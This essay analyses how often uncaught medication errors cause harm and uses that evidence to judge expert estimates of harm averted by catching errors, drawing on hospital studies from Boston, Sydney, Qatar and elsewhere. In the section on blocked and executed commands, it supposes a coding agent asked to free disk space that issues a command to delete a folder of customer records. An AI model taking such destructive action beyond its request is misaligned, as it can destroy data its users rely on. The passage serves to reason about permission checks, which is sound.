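# How often uncaught errors cause harm, and what that says about the harm prevented by catching them

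## Why the errors nobody stopped matter for judging those that were

Hospitals check prescriptions before patients get the drugs. Companies that use AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) can likewise check a command before it runs. The value of a check depends on the harm that the mistakes it stops would have done. Nobody can observe that harm, because those mistakes never took effect, so experts have to estimate it. But some mistakes get past every check, and how often they hurt someone is independent evidence on whether the experts' estimates are believable. Most of that evidence comes from hospitals.

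In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders 1 mg of morphine for a child on a hospital ward, writing it as "1.0 mg". The decimal point disappears on a faxed copy, so the order reads 10 mg. A pharmacist notices and phones the doctor. On another ward, the same error happens with a child of the same age and weight, but nobody notices and a nurse injects 10 mg. That child may stop breathing, or may sleep heavily and wake up fine, and the staff can record which happened. For the first child, there is no such outcome to record, so any claim about what 10 mg would have done is a judgment.

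Errors like this happen regularly in hospitals. Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*, counted more than 250 of them over five years at one children's hospital. Pharmacists intercepted nearly half. More than a third arose while the drug was being given, when it was too late for a pharmacist to intervene. Almost 30% would have been underdoses, according to *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) in the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, so the label "tenfold error" doesn't specify the danger.

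### Errors and injuries

*Medication Administration Safety* (2008), a handbook chapter from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a common definition of *medication error*: any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a medicine or to harm. An error is *intercepted* if a person or a safeguard stops it before it takes effect, and *escaped* otherwise, whether or not it hurts anyone. An *adverse drug event* (ADE) is an injury from the use of a medicine, and it is preventable if an error caused it.

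A *potential ADE* is an error that could have injured the patient but did not. According to Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, such errors fail to injure either by chance or because someone intercepts them. The term therefore covers both the order that the pharmacist caught and the overdose that the other child slept off. AHRQ calls both of them near misses, but only the second is evidence about what happens when nobody catches an error.

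The classic counts come from two Boston hospitals. Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995), in *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, followed 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units over six months. Nurse investigators went through every chart daily and asked nurses and pharmacists about incidents, and two reviewers then classified each incident independently. They found 247 ADEs and 194 potential ADEs. With the finer split in AHRQ's *System and equipment changes could reduce hospital medication errors*, the groups nest like this:

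- All medication errors, including a great many too trivial to injure anyone (the study left these out)
  - Errors able to injure: 264 events
    - Preventable ADEs, where the error did injure: 70
    - Potential ADEs, where it did not: 194
      - Intercepted: 83
      - Escaped without injury: 111

No error caused the remaining 177 ADEs. Such events are usually side effects of the right drug given at the right dose.

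Bürkle, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *A new approach to identify, classify and count drugrelated events*, argue that the number of errors need not match the number of ADEs, because an error is something a person does and an ADE is something that happens to a patient's body. In one of their emergency-department cases, a single drug that the patient had no reason to take caused both a faint and a movement disorder. In another, two errors with one drug led to a single heart rhythm disturbance. They add that a small fraction of errors may even benefit the patient.

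### How experts estimate the harm prevented

An averted-harm estimate is a multiplication. Start with $N$ intercepted errors. For each error $i$, a panel of experts judges the probability $p_i$ that it would have caused harm if nobody had stopped it. The expected number of injuries prevented is then

$$\text{averted harm} = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N = N \times \bar{p},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the panel's average probability. Health economists go one step further and multiply by the cost of an injury. Anyone with access to the records can count $N$. The difficulty is all in $\bar{p}$.

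Yakti, Al-Badriyeh and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical pharmacists' interventions for preventing adverse events in critically ill neonates*, applied this method to 513 changes that pharmacists made to the treatment of 150 newborns in intensive care in Qatar. A panel of three pharmacists and a neonatologist used a five-step scale of probabilities (0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6). Averaged across the panel and summed over the interventions, the probabilities come to about 67 prevented ADEs, or 13 per 100 interventions. More than half of the 67 comes from 88 interventions that the panel put at 0.4. If the panel had put those 88 at 0.1, the next step down, the total would have been about 41, and the data contain no outcome that could show which rating is right.

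Yakti and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the probabilities, but they varied the probabilities by only about 15% in either direction, a narrow range for a scale that jumps from 0.1 to 0.4. Al-Badriyeh, Aboelbaha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the economic impact of clinical pharmacist interventions*, used the same scale and the same 15% range for 331 interventions at a women's hospital, and they acknowledge that the probabilities rest on assumptions.

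*A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* matched each problem's category on a standard severity index to a probability on the five-step scale, rather than judging the probability case by case. This seems like a mistake, or at least a large assumption, because how badly an error could injure someone is different from how likely it is to do so. The same caution applies to *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors*, a study of 11 hospitals in which raters judged nearly half of the intercepted errors to have potentially serious consequences. Those ratings describe what could have happened, but estimating averted harm requires knowing what would have happened and how often.

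Uncaught errors provide an outside check on a panel's judgments about intercepted ones. If few uncaught errors cause harm, but the panel expects that many comparable intercepted errors would have, the panel needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation. For example, pharmacists may catch the worst errors because those look the most alarming.

### A share of which errors?

That check depends heavily on which errors count as comparable. A *harm rate* is the share of some group of escaped errors that caused actual harm, and the choice of group can change the figure more than any fact about drugs or patients. Published shares often include intercepted errors in the denominator, which lowers them because an intercepted error cannot hurt anyone.

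Three shares from 1990s research show the spread:

- Of *all* errors, trivial ones included, about 1 in 100 caused an ADE in *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995).
- Of all errors *able to injure*, intercepted or not, 70 of 264 did so in the Boston cohort, or 27%.
- Of errors able to injure that *escaped*, 70 of 181 did so in the same cohort, or 39%. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) has a name for this group, "nonintercepted serious medication errors".

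If the lowest of these rates, 1 in 100, applied to the 513 interventions in Qatar, the pharmacists would have prevented about 5 injuries, and the panel's estimate of 67 would be more than ten times too high. If the highest, 39%, applied, they would have prevented about 200, and the panel's estimate would be far too low. Neither conclusion is sound, because sick newborns in Qatar differ from adults in Boston, but that difference is the smaller problem. A critic and a defender of the panel could each pick a published figure that supports their view and do the arithmetic correctly.

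The tenfold errors at the children's hospital show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of the 252 errors, 22 (9%) hurt a patient. Among those that pharmacists didn't intercept, the share was roughly one in six. The share among errors that nobody caught is higher still if nurses and others also intercepted some, and Patient Safety Solutions describes the vast majority of the 252 as intercepted.

Escaped errors that were able to injure are a natural comparison group because they resemble the errors a pharmacist bothers to stop, but experts have to judge which errors belong in it. Reviewers who include more harmless errors lower the group's harm rate, and stricter reviewers raise it, without any change in what happened to patients. The rate is therefore only partly an outside check. It also depends on detection, because an injury leaves traces in the chart while an escaped error that did nothing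 may leave none, and every harmless error that investigators miss raises the rate.

*The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* reports that 166 of 398 errors in Japanese psychiatric wards, or 42%, caused an injury. The researchers judged only 46 of the 398 to carry no risk. The high injury rate probably reflects which errors came to the researchers' attention, since Japanese psychiatric wards are surely not forty times as dangerous as American ones. The largest group of errors, 39%, arose at the monitoring stage, when staff should watch for a drug's effects and respond to them. Such lapses are probably easiest to notice once the drug has already made the patient ill.

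### Interception depends on where the error starts

Comparable errors should also come from the same stage of the process. In a hospital, a doctor orders a drug, someone transcribes the order, the pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it. In the Boston cohort, Bates and colleagues report that staff intercepted 48% of errors made at the ordering stage and 0% of those made at the administration stage. Leape and colleagues give the counts behind this pattern, but list two intercepted administration errors instead of none.

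| Stage | Errors | Intercepted | Escaped, no injury | Escaped, injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
| Administration | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |
| All | 334 | 91 (27%) | 156 | 87 |

(The total is 334 and not 264 because some events involved several errors. If a doctor orders an overdose, the pharmacy dispenses it and a nurse gives it, Leape and colleagues count an error at each of the three stages.)

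Staff catch more of the errors made at ordering because a pharmacist and a nurse still have to handle the order, whereas no one else checks a drug that a nurse is about to give. Nurses made 86% of all the interceptions, mostly of mistakes other people had made. The type of error matters much less than the stage at which it arises. Among wrong doses, for example, staff intercepted 35 of the 50 that arose at ordering but only 2 of the 34 that arose at administration.

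As a result, the intercepted and escaped errors are different mixtures. Ordering errors make up 69% of the intercepted ones and 28% of the escaped ones, while about half of the escaped errors arose at administration. Pool all the escaped errors and 36% caused an injury. Among escaped *ordering* errors it was 41 of 67, or 61%; among escaped administration errors, 32%. A panel that judges intercepted prescriptions should face the 61%, and a critic who confronts it with the pooled 36% is mostly confronting it with nurses' slips at the bedside. (The numbers are small, and every one of these errors had already passed the reviewers' test of being able to injure, so 61% is no estimate for prescribing errors in general.)

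The share of errors intercepted also varies between hospitals. Staff in Boston caught 83 of 194 potential ADEs (43%), compared with 12% in the Japanese psychiatric study. Where interception is that rare, the uncaught errors will include many of a kind that a Boston nurse would have stopped.

### A blocked command and one that ran

An AI agent can produce the same pair of cases as the two morphine orders. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent issues a command to delete a folder of customer records. If a permission check refuses the command, the folder stays and the result is a *blocked action*. On a machine without the check, the same command runs and the result is an *executed agent error*, the counterpart of an escaped medication error, whose effects can be observed. The folder may turn out to be an old copy that nobody needed, the developer may restore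 it from last night's backup, or it may have been the only copy.

In medicine, harm means injury to the patient, so a wrong dose that has no effect is an error without harm, even if it frightens the staff. Injuries also vary in severity. Bates and colleagues judged 43% of the preventable ADEs in Boston serious and 20% life-threatening, and none was fatal. For agents, the closest equivalent is a loss of data, money or privacy that nobody can restore. Deleting a folder is therefore a harm only if some of it can't be recovered, such as records that customers added after the last backup. A payment to the wrong account is a harm if the bank can't reverse it. Emailing a customer list to a stranger is a harm immediately, because the disclosure can't be undone.

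The denominator again needs care, because "one in twenty of the agent's mistakes did damage" could refer to every mistaken command the agent issued, to the ones that ran, or to the ones that ran and that a reviewer judged destructive. The harm rate for executed errors also depends partly on the machines they ran on, which has no close parallel on the ward. A child's capacity to absorb an overdose doesn't have to be set up in advance, as a backup does. The same delete command can be harmless at a company that copies its data every hour and ruinous at one that never does.

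## Hospital errors followed to their outcome

Estimating a harm rate requires many cases like the second morphine order. Researchers have to collect errors without knowing how each one turned out, and then trace what happened to every patient. Both steps are slow, because someone has to audit thousands of prescriptions or observe nurses for months, and clinicians then have to review the charts. One Sydney team took from 2019 to 2021 just to judge which errors had done harm. Some researchers do only the first step. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, for example, observers watched nurses in five Malaysian neonatal intensive care units, and an expert panel then rated how much harm each error could have done to the baby.

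### Forty harmful errors, several harm rates

The lowest harm rate, 0.9% (5 injuries from 530 errors), comes from *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events*. The researchers followed 379 consecutive admissions to three medical wards over 51 days. Pharmacists reported errors, and nurses checked every chart and medication sheet. The team also collected suspected injuries from ward staff and a daily chart review, and two reviewers classified each one. They linked 5 of the 25 adverse drug events to errors.

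More than half of the 530 errors (53%) involved at least one missing dose. Missing one dose of a laxative rarely hurts anybody, so the 0.9% is a poor guide to how often an overdose causes harm. Excluding the errors with missing doses would raise the rate to only 2%, even if all five injuries came from the other errors. The rate is much higher among errors able to injure. The researchers counted 35 potential ADEs besides the five injuries, so 5 of these 40 errors, or one in eight, did injure someone.

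A trial at a Sydney children's hospital shows the same effect with larger numbers. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022), wards switched from paper to electronic prescribing in random order. Pharmacists from outside the hospital audited 26,369 orders and found 4,341 clinical errors, mostly duplicated drugs and wrong doses, routes or frequencies. They scored each error's potential harm from 1 to 5. The 1,165 errors that scored 3 ("temporary harm requiring intervention") or higher counted as potential adverse drug events (ADEs).

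Only 368 errors went to the panels that looked for actual harm. Before referring a case, clinically trained researchers read the patient's records and removed errors that never reached the child, such as a wrong dose that nobody gave. The 368 are therefore errors that reached a child and could have caused injury, which makes them the right comparison group for a panel's estimate. Westbrook and colleagues give no other reason for the drop from 1,165 errors to 368. If this screen explains all of it, about two-thirds of the dangerous-looking orders never took effect. The records contain signs of staff noticing an error in only about 13% of all cases, so staff can't have knowingly stopped most of these orders unless they usually left no trace of doing so. Presumably many orders lapsed for ordinary reasons, such as a change of treatment or a discharge.

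The panels found evidence of harm in 21 of 172 patients (12.2%). The harm was minor in 8 patients, moderate in 12 and serious in 1. These 21 patients had experienced 40 of the errors, or 0.9% of all the prescribing errors, 3.4% of the potential ADEs and 10.9% of the errors that the panels examined.

The right figure for checking an averted-harm estimate depends on when the safeguard acts. A pharmacist stops an order before anyone has prepared the drug. If the pharmacist had missed it, a nurse might have queried it or the doctor might have changed the treatment anyway, so 3.4% is a closer guide than 10.9%. It is probably somewhat too low, since the 1,165 include orders that pharmacists themselves stopped. When a nurse notices the wrong syringe at the bedside, the drug is about to be given, so 10.9% is the fairer comparison. Panels that judge pharmacists' interventions can easily overlook this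 difference because they picture the patient receiving the drug.

### Dangerous errors at the bedside

Staff intercept almost none of the errors made while giving a drug, as the Boston counts showed. *Adverse drug events caused by serious medication administration errors* (Kale, Keohane and colleagues, 2012) examined such errors. In its note on the study, AHRQ called the share of potential adverse drug events that end in injury "controversial".

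Kale and colleagues started from an earlier project in which trained nurses watched coworkers give 14,041 doses on 35 adult units and compared each dose with the doctor's order. The nurses found 1,271 errors. Pairs of clinicians had judged that 133 of these could cause serious or life-threatening harm, and the researchers used patients' charts to trace what happened after each of the 133.

Before opening a chart, the reviewers wrote down which injuries the error might cause and how soon. For a patient who had received half the prescribed dose of a heart rhythm drug, they listed a racing heart and dangerous rhythms. For heparin, a blood thinner, injected into a vein instead of under the skin, they listed bruising and bleeding. Listing the injuries in advance made it harder to blame the error for whatever went wrong later. The search found 35 candidate events, and two reviewers independently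 decided whether each was an injury and whether the error had caused it. They judged that ten met both criteria, a harm rate of 7.5%.

The injuries were also milder than one might expect from the errors' ratings. Six of the ten were "significant", a category for symptoms such as dizziness or headache that pose little threat to life function. Three were serious. In the one life-threatening case, a kidney transplant patient received a steroid on the wrong day, which contributed to rejection of the organ. So of 133 errors that clinicians had thought could cause serious or life-threatening harm, 4 (3%) did.

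Kale and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 6.98% to 8.01% for the harm rate. That can't be right for ten events. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that rest on few events, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 10/133$, $n = 133$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval runs from 4.1% to 13.3%. An interval as narrow as the published one would require a sample of roughly 10,000 errors. For the 3% rate of serious harm, the published interval is 2.12% to 3.6% and the Wilson interval is 1.2% to 7.5%. The headline projection is more than 4,200 preventable injuries a year at a hospital that gives six million doses, but with the 4.1% to 13.3% interval it could be anywhere from about 2,300 to 7,600.

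The 1,271 errors don't include doses given too early or too late, although Kale and colleagues say they do. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), the report of the original project, reports 776 errors unrelated to timing on some units and 495 on others, which add up to 1,271. Ten injuries from 1,271 errors would be 0.8%, but this is a minimum, because nobody followed 1,138 of the errors to their outcome.

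*Risk Factors Associated with Medication Administration Errors in Children* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a later study at the Sydney children's hospital, in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,137 doses to 1,530 children. There was at least one error in 1,899 doses (37%), and 489 doses had a potentially serious one. A panel found evidence of actual harm after 67 of those 489 doses (14%). That is nearly twice the rate in the adult study, even though the Sydney study used a lower threshold for "potentially serious".

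Among doses with a potentially serious error, those given into a vein did harm more often than those given by mouth. Harm followed 24 of 232 oral doses (10%), 14 of 83 infusions (17%) and 29 of 145 direct injections (20%). Nurses gave most of these direct injections faster than recommended. The 29 harmful injections were 12% of *all* the direct injections observed, including those given correctly. A single harm rate for "bedside errors" hides the nearly twofold difference between oral doses and direct injections, so a panel's judgments of intercepted injections should not be compared with a rate based mostly on drugs given by mouth.

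The study also shows that ratings of potential harm can be misleading. When nurses used the electronic system instead of paper charts, the odds that an error was rated potentially serious were 29% higher, but the odds of actual harm were 45% lower.

In *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024) counted the same observations by error instead of by dose. One dose can contain several errors, such as the wrong volume of fluid given at the wrong speed. They found 2,883 errors, of which 903 were potentially serious, and 144 of those 903 (16%) were associated with harm.

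Neither count includes the full effect of the most dangerous mistakes, because the observers had instructions to step in if they saw an error that could be dangerous. Doing otherwise would have been unethical, but it means the observers intercepted some of the errors most likely to injure a child, and the harm rate is based only on the errors they let happen.

### Intensive care and the operating theatre

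Maaskant, Tio and colleagues (2018), in *Medication audit and feedback by a clinical pharmacist decrease medication errors*, studied a 12-bed children's intensive care unit in Amsterdam. Investigators looked for errors by comparing discharged patients' records with local protocols and the Dutch children's formulary, and added errors from the hospital's incident reports. A senior doctor and a pharmacist then decided which suspected errors were real and which had done harm. In the six months before the unit brought in a pharmacist to audit prescriptions, 23 of 153 errors (15%) were harmful. All the harm was temporary, but six of the errors prolonged a child's stay in intensive care.

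These were fairly ordinary mistakes. Omissions made up 60%, and most errors were made during prescribing. After the pharmacist started, 6 of 90 errors (7%) did harm. The fall could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the pharmacist caught the worst errors, since the pharmacist and the attending doctor chose the highest-risk patients for the audit. If so, the errors that still got through were milder than the ones the pharmacist stopped, and using the harm rate of the uncaught errors would underestimate the value of the pharmacist's work.

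The rate is higher still in the operating theatre. In *Evaluation of Perioperative Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), anaesthesia staff observed 277 operations and identified 153 errors, of which 51 (33%) led to an ADE. Another 70 could have caused harm but didn't, so 42% of the potentially harmful errors caused harm. Three groups of correspondents challenged the study, and Nanji and Bates replied in *Medication Errors in the Perioperative Setting* (2016). A high rate is still plausible because anaesthetists inject fast-acting drugs into patients who are attached to monitors, so a drop in blood pressure is more likely to follow an error and is almost impossible to miss.

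### Why the rates differ

The table groups the results by the kind of error in the denominator. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Errors in the denominator | Source | Errors | Harmful | Harm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found | *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events*, adult wards | 530 | 5 | 0.9% (0.4–2.2) |
| | Westbrook and colleagues, children's prescriptions | 4,341 | 40 | 0.9% (0.7–1.3) |
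| | Li and colleagues, children's doses | 2,883 | 144 | 5.0% (4.3–5.9) |
| | Maaskant and colleagues, children's intensive care, before the pharmacist | 153 | 23 | 15% (10–22) |
| | *Evaluation of Perioperative Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, operations | 153 | 51 | 33% (26–41) |
| Able to injure, whether or not they reached the patient | Westbrook and colleagues | 1,165 | 40 | 3.4% (2.5–4.6) |
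| | *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* | 40 | 5 | 13% (5–26) |
| Able to injure, at the bedside or known to have reached the patient | Kale and colleagues, adults' doses | 133 | 10 | 7.5% (4–13) |
| | Westbrook and colleagues | 368 | 40 | 11% (8–14) |
| | Li and colleagues | 903 | 144 | 16% (14–18) |

(The intervals treat every error as a separate event. The 40 harmful prescribing errors fell on only 21 children and the 144 harmful bedside errors on only 67 doses, so the true uncertainty in those rows is wider. In both Sydney studies, the rates for "all errors" also assume that no error with a low potential score did harm, because the panels didn't look at those.)

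The seriousness of the errors explains much of the spread in the rates. In the Sydney trial, the rate is twelve times as high in the bottom block as in the top one, although the hospital, the children and the 40 harmful errors are the same. The rates also vary much less in the bottom block, from 7.5% to 16%, compared with 0.9% to 33% in the top one.

Seriousness can't explain the top block, where every row claims to count all errors. For the gap between Sydney's 0.9% and Amsterdam's 15%, it helps to split the harm rate into two parts:

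$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{harmful errors per 1,000 orders}}{\text{all errors per 1,000 orders}}$$

For every 1,000 prescriptions, Sydney had 165 errors, of which 1.5 caused harm (0.9%), and Amsterdam had 23, of which 3.4 caused harm (15%). Prescriptions in Amsterdam's intensive care unit therefore led to harm about twice as often, while the Sydney pharmacists recorded seven times as many errors. Maaskant and colleagues found only 2.3 errors per 100 prescriptions in Amsterdam but cite 5 to 24 as the usual range for children in hospital. They probably used a stricter definition or missed many harmless errors, although Amsterdam's doctors may also have been more careful. Most of the difference between 0.9% and 15% therefore reflects how many errors the researchers recorded, and only a minor part could reflect how sick the children were.

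Frailty is still a natural explanation for that remaining factor of two, though the evidence for it is thin. A child on a ventilator is less able to tolerate a mistake and receives stronger drugs. *Preventable adverse drug events in hospitalized patients* compared intensive care with ordinary wards and found that, after adjusting for the number of drugs ordered, preventable and potential ADEs were no more likely in intensive care. That comparison measures events per drug, so it doesn't show whether a given error hurts a frailer patient more often.

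In the larger Boston cohort, 39% of uncaught errors that could have injured a patient did so. The figures in this table are lower, mainly because the studies detected errors differently. The Boston investigators searched charts for incidents, so they were more likely to miss errors that caused no harm. In the studies in the bottom block, researchers first looked for errors by watching every dose or auditing every order, so they also found dangerous errors that had no visible effect. *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients*, a systematic review, cites a similar result from an intensive care unit, where researchers using direct observation found more preventable injuries but also more potential ADEs per injury. The lower figures therefore seem more trustworthy.

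The panel in Qatar estimated that 513 interventions prevented 67 injuries. The rates in the bottom block imply between 38 and 82, so the panel's estimate looks reasonable if all 513 problems were dangerous and would have reached the babies. The 3.4% rate from the Sydney prescriptions, which allows for orders that never took effect, lowers the estimate to about 18.

### Deciding whether the error did it

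Each of these harm rates depends partly on judgment. Many hospital patients develop low blood pressure, bleeding or confusion without any error, so someone has to decide whether the drug mistake was the cause.

In the adult bedside study, the reviewers rejected 25 of 35 candidate events. They rated eight of the remaining ten "very likely" to be due to the error and two "more likely than not". Counting only the eight would give a harm rate of 6%, and counting all 35 candidates would give 26%. The two reviewers agreed perfectly about which events to accept. This is encouraging but doesn't show that they were right, since both read the same charts and could have made the same mistakes. They agreed less well on severity, with a kappa of 0.57 before they discussed the cases (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

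The Sydney panels were less sure that the errors had caused the harm. Among the 21 children with harm, they called the link to the error possible in 9, probable in 8 and certain in 4. The rate of harm by patient is 12.2% with all 21, 7.0% without the "possible" cases, and 2.3% with only the certain ones. The 7.0% figure uses roughly the same standard of proof as the adult study and is close to that study's 7.5%. Part of the apparent difference between the two hospitals therefore comes from how much doubt the reviewers accepted.

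A comparison group would reduce the reliance on opinion. If researchers matched each patient who got a wrong dose with similar patients who got the right one, they could subtract the bleeds and drops in blood pressure that would have happened anyway. Neither team did this when it judged harm. Still, an error that reached the patient is easier to judge than one that was caught, because reviewers can examine what happened to the patient instead of imagining what would have happened.

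### Injuries that nobody recorded

Reviewers can only find harm that left evidence in the records. Kale and colleagues point out that charts often omit symptoms that only the patient can report, such as nausea or pain. This problem is presumably worse for infants, who can't describe their symptoms.

Harm is even harder to judge when nobody noticed the error. If a nurse knows that a child has received too much of a drug that can damage the kidneys, someone will order blood tests. If nobody knows, there may be no test results for a panel to read two years later. For more than 80% of prescribing errors in the Sydney trial, the records showed no sign that staff had noticed them. Westbrook and colleagues say that their panels generally treated the absence of documented harm as the absence of harm, so the true rate is probably higher. Staff often missed errors even when the harm was visible. Li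 and colleagues report that staff had detected only 7 of 40 prescribing errors associated with actual harm.

Westbrook and colleagues compare their Sydney trial with earlier work by Holdsworth's team, which gives some evidence of how much harm the charts miss. Holdsworth's team reviewed records as events unfolded and interviewed staff soon afterwards. Before electronic prescribing, they found 3.8 harmful errors per 100 admissions, compared with 0.79 in Sydney. Not all of that gap is missed harm, because they also counted errors in giving drugs and included intensive care.

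*Developing a process to measure actual harm from medication error* (2024) describes all 566 cases that the Sydney panels reviewed, from both the prescribing and the bedside studies. The panels found harm in 89 (16%). When they found none, they also rated their confidence, and they were "very confident" in only 65% of those cases. They had some doubt about the rest, roughly 160 cases. If a quarter of these did involve harm, the overall share with harm would be 23% instead of 16%.

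Some injuries also appear only after the follow-up ends. In *Pilot of a novel patient-led intervention for postdischarge from hospital management*, a study of 31 older patients in general practice, one patient did not get a laxative that the hospital had recommended, and another did not get a recommended drug to protect against bone loss. A clinician searched their records and found no harm. That is fairly convincing for the laxative, since constipation would show up within days or weeks. But a fracture caused by missing the bone drug may not happen for years, so records from soon after discharge are very weak evidence that the error was harmless.

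Finally, staff notice some errors after the patient has received the drug. A nurse may correct an overdose after two doses instead of ten, or give an antidote before the child stops breathing. Researchers then count an uncaught error that caused no harm, although the patient might have been hurt if nobody had intervened. The observed harm rate therefore depends on staff continuing to monitor patients. It can be used to estimate what one pharmacist adds to a ward where others would monitor patients anyway, but it would understate the harm on a ward where only the pharmacist was checking for errors.

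## What incident reports can and cannot show

Following a few hundred errors to their outcome takes a research team years. Incident reports are much quicker to study because hospitals and regulators already collect them, and most include what happened to the patient. But the share of reported errors that caused harm ranges from 6% to 100% across four collections of medication errors, even after excluding errors that never reached a patient. Differences between drugs or patients could hardly explain so wide a range. The share depends mostly on who files the reports and what prompts them to.

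### From 6% to 100%

In hospitals, nurses file most of the reports, usually about a mistake they have noticed on their own ward. Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, read 775 reports from Sweden and could determine the consequences in 740. About 452 of the errors reached the patient, and 27 of those (6%) caused harm, all of it temporary. (The published counts differ by a few cases, which doesn't change the percentage.)

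*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* (Manias, Street and colleagues, 2021) is an audit of 11,540 medication errors that staff at 16 Australian hospitals reported voluntarily over 18 months. Of these, 9,589 reached the patient, and 762 of those (8%) may have caused harm. Five errors may have contributed to a death. Doctors made 22% of the errors but filed fewer than 2% of the reports.

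The share is far higher in Korean community pharmacies. Han, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists*, found 521 errors that reached a patient and had a known outcome, and 400 of them (77%) were harmful. The source of the reports probably explains much of the roughly tenfold gap with the Swedish nurses. Han and colleagues combined voluntary reports with claims on pharmacists' liability insurance, and a claim normally starts with a patient who says that a mistake hurt them. Another 540 reports don't give the outcome, but even if all of those errors had reached a patient and caused no harm, the harmful share would still be 38%.

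The Korean data also suggest that pharmacists report other people's mistakes differently from their own. Of 8,098 prescribing errors in the collection, 97% were near misses, compared with 18% of 605 dispensing errors. A pharmacist who spots a doctor's mistake can report it quickly through the billing software, while one who picks the wrong box and puts it back has little reason to report it. If many such near misses go unreported, the data overstate how often dispensing errors reach patients. Dispensing errors may also be harder to catch, since the pharmacist is often the last professional to handle the drug.

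Cases from a Finnish authority that investigates inappropriate care are at the top of the range. *What Severe Medication Errors Reported to Health Care Supervisory Authority Tell* (Linden-Lahti, Takala and colleagues, 2021) analysed 58 of them. The errors killed 21 patients, severely harmed 9 and harmed 19 less severely. Staff caught three other errors before they reached the patient, and the researchers could not assess the harm in the remaining six cases. All 49 assessable errors that reached a patient therefore did harm. The researchers did not select cases by severity, but harmful errors were already more likely to reach the authority, because its cases start with complaints from patients or relatives, or with notifications from employers or the police.

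| Collection | What usually prompts a report | Reached the patient, outcome known | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottell and colleagues, Sweden | Staff notice an error | 452 | 27 (6%) |
| Manias and colleagues, Australia | Staff notice an error | 9,589 | 762 (8%) |
| Han and colleagues, Korea | A pharmacist notices an error or a patient makes a claim | 521 | 400 (77%) |
| Linden-Lahti and colleagues, Finland | Someone complains or notifies the authority | 49 | 49 (100%) |

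A Wilson interval for the Finnish share runs from 93% to 100%. This narrow range accounts only for chance, not for the harmless errors that nobody complained about, so it is useless for estimating how often escaped errors cause harm.

### When monitoring counts as harm

The Australian figure could equally be given as 82% by including the 7,095 cases in which the error reached the patient and staff had to monitor or treat the patient to confirm that there was no harm. Manias and colleagues group these cases with the harmful ones as "possible or probable harm", for a total of 7,857 of 9,589. Cottell and colleagues count the equivalent Swedish category as harmless.

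Hospitals also seem to use this category differently. It contains 74% of the Australian errors that reached a patient but only 18% of the Swedish ones. The 82% figure would be badly wrong for checking a panel's estimate of injuries prevented, because an extra blood test that comes back normal is not an injury.

Some of the Swedish "no harm" ratings are doubtful too. After a tubing mistake, one patient with chronic lung disease breathed air instead of oxygen, and their blood oxygen fell to a dangerously low 74%. It recovered once staff connected the oxygen, so the case counts as monitoring without harm. Another patient took methotrexate at 15 mg a day instead of 15 mg a week and noticed only after swallowing the pills. Cottell and colleagues rate this as harmless, but methotrexate poisoning can take days to appear, so a nurse who reports the error straight away can't include it.

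The share of incidents with no injury also differs between reporting systems within one country. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a review of research from 2002 to 2008, reports that 69% of medication incidents involved no injury in South Australia's older reports, compared with 85% to 87% in Western Australia's.

### How harmless errors go missing

An error enters a collection of incident reports only if somebody notices it and has a reason to report it. An injury makes both more likely. Staff look for a cause when a patient collapses, and a relative may complain, but an overdose that the patient sleeps through may go unnoticed. *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, a study of Dutch reports, adds that staff may report serious errors sooner than others.

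A short formula shows how much this matters. Let $h$ be the true harm rate among escaped errors and $s$ the share of reported errors that are harmful. Let $r_1$ be the chance that someone reports a harmful error, and $r_0$ the chance that someone reports a harmless one. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

Suppose one escaped error in ten does harm, which is close to what the follow-up studies found for errors that could cause injury. The true odds of harm are then 1 to 9. If people are 30 times as likely to report a harmful error as a harmless one, the odds among reports are 30 to 9, and the harmful share of reports is 77%, the same as in Korea. If nobody reports harmless errors, $r_0$ is zero and the share is 100% for any harm rate above zero. The Finnish result is therefore compatible with almost any harm rate.

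Incident reports can also understate how often errors cause harm. Manias and colleagues suggest that voluntary systems may encourage staff to report near misses and errors that were unlikely to hurt anyone. A minor error, such as a missed vitamin tablet, is easy to admit to. Staff also can't report that an error caused an injury if they never connect the two, and in the Sydney prescribing trial they often didn't.

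The Swedish and Australian figures of 6% and 8% are near the lower end of the follow-up rates, but they deserve little trust because hospital reports are biased in both directions. The reports include trivial mistakes, which lowers the harmful share, and leave out many harmless errors that nobody noticed, which raises it. These biases may roughly cancel, but we can't tell from the reports whether they do.

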